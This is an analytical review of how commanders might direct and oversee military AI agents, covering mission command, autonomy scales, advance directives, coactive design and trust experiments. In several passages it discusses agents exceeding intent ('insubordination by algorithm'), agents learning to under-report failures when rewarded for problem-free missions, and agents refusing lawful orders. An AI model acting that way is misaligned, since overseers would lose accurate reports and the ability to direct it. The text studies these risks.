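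An enemy will try to cut a military robot's signal, so a machine that depends on a constant, high-capacity link has an obvious weak point. Hepworth and colleagues cite research by Baltzer and others on reconnaissance swarms, which found that meaningful human control may be impossible where a human cannot stay connected. A machine that already has its commander's intent can keep working without the link. This is a strong argument against continuous control, but it does not show that intent is the best substitute. Carey's map of pre-approved cells and Oktenli's rule that an agent aborts if nobody authorises a grave action also work without a link.

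The argument from speed relies on the OODA loop, a model of fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster should gain an advantage. AI can shorten the cycle, but much of the gain disappears if the agent waits for a human in each cycle. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that forces need a command relationship to benefit from AI's speed.

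The value of speed depends on the task. Viher (2020), writing in the Croatian military journal *Strategos*, accepts full autonomy for defending vehicles, ships and aircraft against missiles, where the threat is unmistakable and a response cannot wait. In other situations, he warns, an enemy can provoke fast machines into killing bystanders, then recruit from an angry population that had previously stayed out of the fight. A thinking enemy is therefore a reason to be cautious about speed as well as a reason to delegate.

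Delegation also frees soldiers' attention. A squad may be able to spare one soldier to drive one robot, but not six to drive six. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a programme called Command of Robotic Systems, which aimed to bring robots into the cycle of intent, trust and understanding that soldiers already use. Operating the machines would then not take up most of the soldiers' attention.

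### A fictional casualty evacuation

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a story. A loitering munition, a weapon that circles before it strikes, hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a nearby soldier unconscious and in need of urgent surgery. Enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air, and a conventional one by land would take more soldiers out of the battle. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle controlled by an AI agent that the army has spent the preceding months training, evaluating and certifying for such missions. A medic loads the casualty, whose vital signs begin streaming to the medic's tablet and the vehicle's console.

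The commander speaks to the vehicle in ordinary language, giving it the priorities, the main limits and the desired end state, which is to deliver the soldier to surgical care. The agent offers three routes:

- **Across open ground:** this is the fastest route, but it has the highest risk of detection and could draw fire onto the rest of the unit.
- **Off-road under trees:** this route has a moderate risk of detection, but debris often blocks it.
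- **Through steep, narrow terrain:** this route has a low risk of detection, but it is slow and could exhaust the vehicle's energy.

For each route, the agent estimates the travel time, the chances of detection and mechanical failure, the energy needed and the complexity of the mission. The commander tries out changes, such as a different speed or more sensitive sensors, and chooses the route under the trees.

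In the order, the commander puts concealment ahead of speed and sets two delegation limits. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above the normal range. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the total travel time. The agent confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints in a back-brief, and the vehicle sets off.

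The ground is unusually dry, and the vehicle raises more dust than expected, which makes the vehicle easier to see. The agent slows down, calculates that this will add 2–3% to the journey, and sends the commander a short message. The commander agrees that the decision fits the intent, but only after the agent has acted. Further on, a fallen tree blocks the track. A detour would add 7%, so the agent has to consult the commander.

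The level of control therefore changes several times on one trip. On the ten-level scale for machines, planning is at about level 3, because the agent narrows the options and the human chooses. The slowdown is at level 7, because the agent acts and then informs the human. A detour above the limit lowers the mission to about level 5, where the agent recommends and the human approves. The commander arranged these changes beforehand by setting a limit, and did not have to pick one level for the whole mission.

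The slowdown also shows that even a short order with a number in it leaves some interpretation to the subordinate. Read literally, the 5% limit covers only departures from the planned route, and the vehicle was still on that route. The agent applied the limit to any delay, as a sensible human driver probably would. An agent that took the order literally could have slowed by 20% without treating that as a breach.

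Hepworth and colleagues invented the evacuation, and they say that the capability is fictional. The agent judges the dust and the commander's wishes correctly because they wrote it that way. The story is also a poor guide to the use of force, since the vehicle attacks nobody. A mistake could still kill the passenger, but someone who wants the closest control over weapons could accept nearly all of this mission.

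### Which principles a machine can meet

Robert Bunker, of the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, assessed how far armed robots could work under mission command. In the abstract of his study, which appeared in Small Wars Journal as *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), he described mission command as meant solely for humans commanding humans. He argued that machines do not feel love, fear or comradeship, and do not understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. The Association of the United States Army, which published the study, quotes his explanation that no military theorist had imagined armed robots. He wanted a full review of how such machines would operate under the doctrine.

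Bunker assessed each of the seven principles in American doctrine. Hepworth and colleagues revised his verdicts in 2026, relying mainly on their evacuation story. The table gives both sets of verdicts and the argument for the revised ones.

| Principle | Bunker's verdict, 2020 | Revised verdict, 2026 | Argument for the revised verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | The machine cannot trust a human, though the commander can gain confidence in the machine |
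| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | The machine can form a working model of the mission, its objectives, its limits and the intent |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent supplies the objectives and limits that guide the machine's choices |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders state the result and the constraints and leave the method open, which suits an autonomous system |
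| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds | The vehicle solves a local problem that nobody explicitly programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines can quantify risks and assess their consequences |
| Competence | Yes | Not assessed | Left out of the comparison |

Viher's review of the study sets out Bunker's reasons. Competence and risk acceptance passed because a program can treat both as calculations. Intent, orders and initiative passed only in part, because machines could handle them in problems with a clear mathematical definition but fell behind humans as complexity grew. Computers had beaten people at chess, go and poker, which have fixed rules, unlike war. Mutual trust failed because it is an emotional bond that grows from shared experience. Bunker also judged machines against seven qualities beginning with C. He thought they could show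 competence and communication, but not character, courage, commitment, compassion or confidence.

Hepworth and colleagues differ from Bunker on shared understanding mostly because they apply a different standard. Bunker had already accepted that a machine can share a logical understanding of a mission, and denied only that it can share a moral one. Hepworth and colleagues agree that a machine lacks human understanding, but they count a working model of the mission as enough. Such a model may be enough for driving a casualty to hospital, but it is less clearly enough when the agent must judge whether a man running from a building is fleeing or attacking.

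The argument about intent and orders is that a mission order, like a problem that planning software can solve, has a goal to reach and limits to respect. This is true, but it does not answer Bunker's point about complexity, because commanders leave much unsaid that a human subordinate fills in from experience. Someone must also encode the intent in a form the machine can act on, as Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge.

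The change on disciplined initiative has the least independent support, because it relies on what the fictional vehicle does. Bunker's assessment is also dated. AI agents now do open-ended work that no system could do in 2020, so winning board games is no longer the limit of what machines can do. Even so, neither assessment tested a machine against the principles.

Both assessments give machines a passing grade on risk acceptance, but they use the term in a weaker sense than doctrine does. Under doctrine, the commander tolerates honest mistakes and answers for the result. In the story, the agent estimates the risk of each route and the commander accepts one. A vehicle that calculates a one in ten chance of its passenger dying on the way has not taken responsibility for that risk.

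Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, reached a more favourable conclusion than Bunker did in the same month. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* treats the seven principles as a guide for commanders who use these weapons. In his view, the principles keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker and maintain attention on people and trust. An officer may benefit from having to state an intent and its limits clearly, even if the machine understands neither in a human sense. This supports using mission command with machines, but it does not show that the machine is a subordinate.

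Hepworth and colleagues recognise that disciplined initiative will be hard to build. Designers cannot predict everything an agent will do, so they would have to match its constraints and preferences to the law, ethics and doctrine that guide the commander's own choices. Commanders would then need realistic training with the agent to learn its limits. They would also have to avoid reading human motives into it. For example, if a supply vehicle kept following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training gave extra weight to familiar signals, the soldiers might mistake this for loyalty.

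### Directives written before the mission

Hepworth and colleagues took the phrase "meaningful human command" from an earlier work of the same name by Devitt (2023), an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist who had a different method in mind. She starts from the premise that training can speed up quick, habitual judgments but not careful deliberation. This makes both very fast and very slow systems difficult to supervise. A cyber defence system may act faster than its operator can follow, while an undersea vehicle may do so little for so long that its operator stops paying attention. A swarm makes too many decisions in parallel for one person to watch.

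Devitt proposes deliberating beforehand. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience to rehearse the mission in simulation. They slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones until humans can follow and judge what happens. The commander then signs an advance control directive, which sets out what the system may do while humans cannot intervene. Devitt's examples are robots searching tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and autonomous responses to cyberattacks.

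A directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can operate in, and the missions it may carry out. It would also cover legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. Finally, it would set out safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged machine, and rules for keeping records. Once contact was restored, the system would give the commander a record of what it had done.

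The model is the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later become unable to decide. Both documents let a person decide calmly about a time when they will be unable to intervene. Both also depend on good information. A patient's consent may be invalid if doctors mislead them, and Devitt argues that a commander given only some of the facts has likewise not freely authorised the system's actions.

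Patients use a care directive to decide what others may do to their own bodies, while commanders may authorise force against other people. The commander's own risks are legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Relatives and doctors can also interpret a care directive as the patient's condition changes, whereas Devitt expects an autonomous system to be unable to change its mind or depart from the authorised actions. That expectation is reasonable for a system with a short list of permitted functions, but doubtful for an AI agent that devises its own steps.

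Devitt admits that much research has failed to link advance care directives to better outcomes, because decisions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. War is at least as hard to foresee. She answers that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. This is sensible, but it makes the machine less useful and doesn't solve the problem of the drone that meets an unexpected funeral procession.

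The directives are also less like mission command than the name they share with Hepworth and colleagues' proposal suggests. Orders to human subordinates leave room for interpretation, whereas Devitt expects orders to machines to list many more options and authorise a path for each. Orders to machines could also call for sacrifices that no commander would ask of people, such as losing a small drone to get a close view of the enemy. A system that carries out a sequence settled in advance is under something closer to prescriptive command. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

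A short statement of intent gives an agent more room to adapt, but a directive gives investigators a fuller account of what a human authorised. An army could use both, setting the outer limits for a type of system in a directive and guiding each mission with a brief statement of intent. Australia, which Devitt uses as a case study, has not adopted her directives.

### Changing the grip

If the level of control should change during an operation, commanders need a way to decide when. *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art* (Pritchard, 2019), a monograph from the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, compares a commander's relation to AI with a person's "grip" on a tool. Its four forms of grip combine two scales. Autonomy is how far the AI may decide and act by itself. Role-exchange is how much of the planning it takes over from people, ranging from employing forces within a human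 design to redesigning the operation.

| Grip | Who designs the operation | Who decides to act | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Humans, with recommendations from AI | Humans | Low risk, at human speed |
| Semi-closed | Mainly AI | Humans | New ideas that humans may struggle to understand |
| Semi-open | Humans | AI, within the human plan | High speed, with more risk of escalation |
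| Fully open | AI | AI, with humans on or out of the loop | The highest speed and risk |

None of the four grips automatically permits lethal force, and Pritchard expects senior commanders or national authorities to keep that decision. A force could use different grips at the same time, for example one at the front and another in a rear area where bypassed enemy units remain. The commander might change grip when operations slow down, the enemy gains the initiative or jamming cuts communications.

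Commanders use mission command to move between grips. The staff prepares the AI, works out when a change of grip may be needed and identifies the authority that change would require. The commander states what conditions must hold first, then weighs trust and risk before making the change. Pritchard notes that an immature AI, like a badly led unit, cannot be trusted, take risks or maintain a shared understanding. In his view, commanders can therefore think about AI in terms they already know.

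Grip separates planning from action, much as Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions do. An officer who approves every action under a semi-closed grip may seem to have full control, even though the AI designed the operation. In the evacuation story, the planning resembles a semi-closed grip, since the agent devises routes and the commander chooses one. The drive is closer to semi-open, but Pritchard's semi-open AI does not interpret intent, whereas the vehicle did when it slowed down. Hepworth and colleagues therefore ask more of a machine than a semi-open grip requires, which is the form Pritchard expected to become the most common.

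Pritchard's scheme is a theory, and he reports no trial of it. He expects commanders who face an enemy with comparable AI to move towards open grips to keep up, which would let the enemy influence how much control they retain. He also warns that an AI cut off under a semi-open grip will gradually work from a different picture of events than the rest of the force, so different parts of the force could carry out different versions of the plan.

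### Commanding agents instead of using them

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) makes the most direct case for calling AI agents subordinates. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, objects to the Pentagon's slogan urging staff to "use" AI, because people use tools but command forces. He considers an agent a subordinate if it can carry out the commander's intent when cut off from contact. He argues that commanders should learn what each agent can do, give it an intent within those abilities, and build trust by watching how it performs without contact.

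Nichols also cites a national security memorandum of June 2026 that called for autonomous systems that "respect the chain of command". He argues that respect requires a choice between following a rule and breaking it, and he knows of no tool that can make one. This argument is weak, since officials may have meant only that the systems should stay within their orders. His comparison with mine-detection dogs is more useful. The US Army classes the dogs as a specialised detection tool, but gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. The example shows that an army can organise something much as it organises a force without settling whether it is a tool.

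Nichols thinks that commanders alone are answerable for the tasks they pass down through a chain of agents. A commander can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails, but an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, so its commander must own every authority and risk. Nichols wants the language of command because it prevents people from blaming their agents. He also insists that units control the models they depend on, since an agent that relies on a company's servers answers to both the company and the unit but can have only one commander.

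His practical experience comes from a hobby he began in 2023, running AI agents on computers in his basement. Dozens of agents now look for underpriced AI hardware to buy. When they fail, he loses his own money, and he accepts that this experience does not carry over to combat. The project is evidence that one trained officer finds mission command a helpful way to direct software, but not that the method would work under attack or with lives at stake.

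Nichols proposes year-long trials in which about six officers each command a unit of AI agents with ten human staff. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and later move to other work, but would not use physical force. Although he calls the agents subordinates, his position on force is close to that of people who want tighter control as the stakes rise.

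## The case against calling AI a subordinate, and against a single scale

Nichols wants officers to say that they command AI agents, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by blaming an agent. Critics of this language answer that AI is equipment, and that the word "subordinate" may lead commanders to credit a machine with loyalty or judgment it does not have. Others object that a scale of levels combines too many things into one number. The two objections are independent, though people often hold both. Sharkey regards autonomous weapons as machines but still sorts control over them into five levels, and some of the sharpest critics of levels want robots to work as teammates.

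### Equipment or subordinate

An order gives soldiers a duty. They have sworn an oath, they could refuse, and a court martial can punish them if they do. An AI agent may carry out an instruction more reliably than a soldier would, but it has made no promise and the instruction gives it no duty. If it does something else, engineers can look for the fault, but there is no offender to try.

In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that a system in a chain of command can exceed its commander's intent when it does something nobody programmed or foresaw. They coined the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for this. They were answering an *InfoWorld* article by Yasmeen Ahmad, which welcomed business databases that reason and act for themselves and praised their "emergent intelligent behavior".

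The phrase fits poorly with the equipment view, because only a subordinate can be insubordinate. A torpedo that circles back is not called insubordinate. The phrase also fails to separate unforeseen behaviour that falls within the commander's intent from unforeseen behaviour that falls outside it, and only the latter is a failure of command. In the evacuation story, the vehicle slows down on a dusty track without a specific order, and its commander approves. An agent must be able to surprise its commander in order to show initiative.

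Annett and Giordano want AI to support human judgment, and they reject the commercial model in which agents are the "primary drivers". One reason is that a good commander sometimes slows the pace of decisions, whereas fast systems on opposing sides could react to each other too quickly for any human to follow. They also doubt that a record of which data an agent weighted most can justify its action. A human subordinate can explain why an attack was right by appealing to principles and to the people it would hurt. Today's agents can write a fluent argument of that kind on request, but this doesn't settle whether any system would apply ethical principles consistently under stress or deliberate enemy interference, a question Annett and Giordano raise.

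Nichols observes that one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, but agents that run on the same model can all fail together. This is another argument for the equipment view, although he draws the opposite conclusion from it. Mission command asks commanders to tolerate a subordinate's honest mistake, which makes sense when the person can learn from it and the rest of the unit would have judged differently. Tolerating a fault present in every copy would be reckless. When an air force finds a cracked wing on one aircraft, it inspects the whole fleet, and a defective agent calls for the same response. Nichols would agree about the inspection, which he compares to retesting an entire missile force after one officer's misconduct.

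### The vehicle that follows its sergeant

Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that stays close to its platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its training. Soldiers might think it has bonded with him and treat it like the platoon's dog, although it is only following a familiar beacon.

Hepworth and colleagues call the example benign, and it is while the sergeant stays with his platoon. Suppose a medic evacuates him with the beacon still on his belt. Soldiers who think the vehicle is loyal to the platoon will expect it to stay with its ammunition, but anyone who knows about the beacon will expect it to follow the ambulance. Explaining its behavior as loyalty does harm because it leads to the wrong prediction. The case is imaginary, though, so it doesn't show how often soldiers would make this mistake or whether the word "subordinate" would make it more likely.

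Soldiers also grow attached to things that are legally equipment. *Military Working Dogs* (Cruse, 2015) shows that US federal law covers military dogs in the same chapter as rifles and helicopters. Air Force kennel masters order a replacement dog with an "Equipment Action Request", and a dog that can no longer work becomes "excess equipment". A dog named Chips received a Silver Star and a Purple Heart in the Second World War, but the authorities later revoked both because decorations were only for humans. One assistant kennel master nevertheless described the dogs as partners and best friends.

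Nichols also uses dogs to answer the equipment view, since the Army labels them equipment but gives them missions. Under the U.S. Army's *Military Working Dog Program* (2007), the clothing and heraldry office of the tank and armaments command managed dogs as a commodity, and units requisitioned them through the supply system. Dog teams still searched for landmines and had to certify annually, and kennel masters kept them ready to deploy.

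But the Army certified teams, each of which included a human handler who received the orders. The precedent therefore fits an agent that works beside a soldier better than one that a commander sends off alone, and Nichols most wants to use the word "subordinate" for the second kind. Cruse argues that Congress should reclassify the dogs as "canine members of the armed forces". Her reasons are medical care, a decent retirement and recognition, which concern what a country owes the dogs and have no bearing on whether an officer should treat software as a subordinate.

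### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

Whatever commanders call an agent, they have to decide how much to leave to it. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives the US defence secretary independent advice, told the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy altogether, although a scale of levels seems a natural way to make such decisions.

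The task force had watched the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions and on roadmaps, most of which drew on popular versions of Sheridan's work. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. Planners treated it as a scale of technical progress, assuming that each level was harder to build than the last and that a vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission. But a drone, like an air-defence battery, can be at several levels at once, and the mix changes when the drone comes in to land.

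Pursuing higher levels of autonomy also drew attention to the machine and away from the people who had to work with it. The Defense Science Board blamed this focus for brittle designs, which did well in expected conditions but needed extra staff to handle other conditions. It also thought that levels added to fears of machines without limits, and reminded commanders that no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

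Under the replacement framework, designers examine a system by echelon, mental task and mission phase. They begin with the people at different echelons: the operator who controls a vehicle and its sensors, the section leader who plans for several vehicles, and the mission commander who judges the overall situation. At each echelon, they decide which mental tasks belong to the person, which to the computer and which to both. They then consider each phase of the mission, because preparation, steady flight, a sudden change of target and landing may each need a different division of work.

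Last, they examine five trade-offs that extra automation can upset: peak performance against resilience, efficiency against thoroughness, central against distributed action, local against global views, and short-term against long-term goals. A software agent that plans a brigade's fuel deliveries could get the first two wrong. It might find a schedule that leaves no tanker idle, which is ideal until a bridge collapses and the brigade needs a spare tanker. It might also carry out that schedule so efficiently that it detects a change in the brigade's direction too late.

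The task force offered its framework as a starting point for the people who design and buy systems. Three years later, Jon Bornstein, who led the Pentagon's autonomy research community, was still presenting it to industry (Bornstein 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*). New scales have kept appearing nevertheless. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five levels and treats the level as a choice developers make regardless of the agent's capabilities. This avoids treating levels as steps in machine intelligence, but assigning one level to a whole agent still hides the differences between the tasks it does at the same time.

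### What a ladder leaves out

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) extends the criticism by separating two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a mistake would have been so costly that a large team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term over-trust for the opposite mismatch, in which a machine has a lot of freedom but little ability. A single scale cannot show which of these machines is more autonomous.

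Strictly read, a level of control measures only how self-directed an AI is, so commanders could avoid this confusion by not treating a level as a measure of competence. Competence is hard to rank anyway. Nichols cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He supports the idea of AI subordinates and wants them certified task by task.

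Bradshaw and colleagues object more fundamentally that a single scale treats work as something to hand over, so that whatever the machine takes on, the human gives up. But people who work together also depend on each other. A Navy SEAL seems about as self-reliant as anyone in uniform, but he needs his team for tasks no individual can do, and the team needs the wider naval mission and the units around it. A machine that does its job well is still a poor partner if it gives no sign of what it is doing, why, or when it will finish, however high its level of autonomy.

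Bradshaw and colleagues also quote a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use any improvement to demand a faster and more intense pace. This is a reason to doubt that delegation will free soldiers' attention, because a squad whose robots need less driving may be given more robots.

### Coactive design on one small task

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned this argument into a method for engineers that starts from how people and machines depend on each other in each part of a job. In one example, taken from Fong's 2001 thesis, a robot can steer around obstacles but cannot always tell whether it could drive through one.

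1. The designers divide the task into parts and list what each part requires. Here someone must sense the obstacle, judge whether it is passable, and steer.
2. They list who could do each part and who could help. In this case the robot performs the task and a distant operator may support it.
3. They rate both by colour. The robot gets green for steering, which it can do alone, and yellow for judging, where it is less than fully reliable. The operator's help with judging is also yellow, because it improves reliability but is not essential.
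4. They choose which kinds of help to support and work out what each one needs. The operator must be able to see the obstacle (observability), the robot must ask before it proceeds (predictability), and the answer must change what the robot does (directability).
5. They build something that meets those needs. Fong used a handheld computer that showed the operator a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.
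6. They check whether the new device has upset any other part of the job, and repeat the process if it has.

The ten-level scale could describe this robot at any one moment. It would not have shown the designers that the operator needed a picture.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and connect it. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it, but this failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it while the script ran. The team then let the operator preview each step and change, repeat or skip it. Over five hose runs they used 50 scripts, half of which needed intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

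They won the contest with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The victory is weak evidence for the method, since the teams also differed in their engineers and software, and Johnson and colleagues grant that a creative designer could have invented the same aids without it. The eight recoveries are more informative because they show what a person could rescue when the design let them intervene, but they required a working link. DARPA restricted bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, and the team accepted a penalty to keep the operator involved, which would not be an option if an enemy jammed the link.

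### A separate setting for each function

If a single number is misleading, a commander could set the level of control for each function separately. The table does this for the surveillance aircraft over the road junction, using four settings. On "free", the agent acts and keeps a log. On "tell", it acts and reports at once. On "ask", it waits for approval. On "human", a person makes the choice and the agent only carries it out.

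| Function | Flying out | Watching the junction | Flying home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route | Free | Tell | Free |
| Filming and recording signals | Free | Free | Tell |
| Labelling a vehicle as hostile | Tell | Ask | Ask |
| Jamming | Ask | Ask | Human |
| Choosing a target for the missile | Human | Human | Human |

The entries are only an illustration, but they show the problem with setting a single level for the whole aircraft. The operator would have to approve every turn if that level were "ask", and would learn about the missile only after it was launched if it were "tell". The table lets a person choose every target, as Sharkey wants, and still leaves most of the flying to the agent. Its columns follow the mission through time, as the Defense Science Board advised. It would also need to state who answers when the agent asks, since the operator may be allowed to approve jamming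 but not labelling a truck as an enemy.

This is more complicated than a single scale. Four settings in each of fifteen boxes allow 4<sup>15</sup> combinations, or slightly more than a billion, for one aircraft. An officer with six aircraft has ninety boxes to keep track of, and may not notice a wrong setting in time. Defenders of levels reasonably reply that designers can study a table for months, but commanders give orders when they are tired, frightened and short of time. Commanders therefore need a few names that everybody already knows and can understand over a bad radio, such as "weapons tight."

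That order could also be a model for a compromise, since air-defence commanders already combine it with a second short scale that sets who must give permission to fire. For an agent with more functions, the staff could fill in a few complete tables before the operation and name each one, for example "watch" or "escort", so that the commander could order any of them with one word.

Unlike levels, the names would not need to be ranked. "Escort" might give the agent more freedom than "watch" over its route but less over its jammer. Officers would still have to remember what each name covers, so exercises should test whether a commander who has just ordered "escort" can say from memory what the aircraft may do without asking.

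## Can trust be mutual, and what should earn an agent more freedom?

A commander who moves an agent from "ask" to "tell" is trusting it more, just as a colonel who stops checking a captain's plans is trusting the captain more. But "trust" means different things in the two cases, and the meaning determines what an officer should find out before loosening control.

### Performance, character and mutual trust

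Performance trust is reliance on something to work as expected, as a driver relies on brakes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) defines trust in this sense, as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. According to Hepworth and colleagues, people who trust a machine too much may miss its errors, while people who trust it too little leave its abilities unused and often make extra work for themselves.

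Trust in character depends on a person's values and motives. A lieutenant who sends a sergeant into an unscouted village cannot predict what the sergeant will do there, but may know him well enough to be sure he won't fire into a crowd to save himself trouble.

Trust in mission command is mutual, so the sergeant also relies on the lieutenant to tell him the truth about the mission and to stand by him after an honest mistake. Hepworth and colleagues agree with Bunker that a machine cannot take part in such trust.

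Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers need something like trust in character before they can properly use an autonomous weapon, and that armed forces currently give them no way to develop it. In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call performance trust "thin" and trust in character "thick". Thin trust means knowing what something will do, which is enough for a rifle. Soldiers also need thick trust in each other, which means knowing why someone acts, because no training can cover every situation in battle. An autonomous weapon adapts to new situations, so soldiers cannot easily predict what it will do. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so they cannot safely work out its reasons as they would a comrade's. Roff and Danks conclude that, for weapons of the near future, more autonomy paradoxically means less trust.

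Their argument treats predictability too much as all or nothing. A commander may not know which route an evacuation vehicle will take and still have good reason to expect it to stay inside a set area and report a long delay. Commanders can have performance trust that an agent will keep to its limits even if they cannot have it in each step, especially if a mechanism outside the agent enforces those limits. The argument is stronger for decisions that the limits leave open, such as whether a man running from a building is a threat.

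Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build the deeper trust. A specialist handler could work with the weapon, as handlers do with military animals. The whole unit could train with it, from boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or armed forces could change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. All three would help, but a handler who has watched an agent for a year may only have become better at predicting it, which is still performance trust, based on more data.

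In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, Balis and O'Neill (2022) define trust in AI as positive expectations of how it will behave, leaving out motive. They acknowledge that purists would call this confidence, and they cite Joanna Bryson's view that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and people can answer for its failures. They also observe that someone who trusts a mature AI system is usually trusting its supplier too. Commanders must be able to trust the system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and the organisation around it, which Balis and O'Neill consider the hardest part. An officer who cannot judge an agent's character can therefore still judge the character of the people who built and certified it.

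McFarland (2022) observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems* that diplomatic talks on regulation focus on whether humans can ensure that these systems behave in specific ways, and hardly consider relying on trust.

### What a machine could offer in return

Balis and O'Neill describe trust between humans and AI as one-way at present, though they accept that a machine could in principle trust a human. An agent could do some of what a trusting subordinate does. Before acting on an order, it could check the digital signature to confirm who sent it, look up whether that officer has authority over the task, and compare the target with a list of protected sites. It could also record how often each operator's reports proved correct, and ask an operator who had been awake for thirty hours to confirm an order.

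An agent that checks a signature is not showing trust, because the check is meant to make trust unnecessary. Balis and O'Neill note that most definitions of trust require the one who trusts to be vulnerable to betrayal. If an agent obeys a forged order, people may die, but the agent probably has nothing of its own to lose.

Checking whether an order is lawful is harder. Software can recognise a hospital on a list, but deciding whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm means weighing that harm against the attack's military value. An agent that gets this wrong may refuse a lawful order or carry out an unlawful one.

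An agent that kept a record of its operators' reliability would come closer to trusting them, because it would rely on some people more than others. This would be performance trust, with the agent relying on a person to perform well as a driver relies on brakes. Commanders might not welcome this, since an agent that discounts a tired officer's mistakes may also discount that officer's sound orders in a crisis.

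Mutual trust also makes soldiers more willing to report their mistakes, because they expect support. Training could lead an agent to give its commander similarly honest reports without the agent feeling any trust. Engineers would need to reward accurate reports of failure as well as success, because an agent rewarded for missions that end with no reported problem may learn to report fewer problems.

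### How people rely on machines in experiments

Research on trust in military AI has mostly studied humans' trust in machines. As Hepworth and colleagues summarize it, a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that trust in robots depended most on the robot's performance and attributes, and less on the people and surroundings.

A small experiment on casualty evacuation fits that pattern. In *Analyzing Human Perceptions of a MEDEVAC Robot in a Simulated Evacuation Scenario* (Jordan, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), 61 students played either a casualty, who rode on a robot, or a bystander in its path. The robot drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 metres a second, or a researcher drove it by remote control at 0.5. Each student experienced every mode twice. On average, they felt safest with the slow autonomous robot, less safe with the remote-controlled one and least safe with the fast autonomous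 one, though the difference between the last two was not significant on every statistical test.

These ratings follow the order of the robot's speeds. The students also didn't know that a person was steering in some runs, so they were not comparing a human driver with a machine. Jordan and colleagues measured feelings of safety, which can differ from trust and from actual safety. A slow vehicle may feel safer to a casualty but keep them under fire for longer.

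*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested how people respond to an AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person saw ten pictures, for seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

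People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer when the advice came from AI, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with some background know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, though, since half the possible advice was correct. Accuracy in using advice is better evidence of calibration. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

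Armed forces need to know whether officers behave the same way. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

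Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. The cadets' behavior is what calibrated trust should look like, but the comparison cannot show that military training caused it, because the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI had become much more familiar, and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

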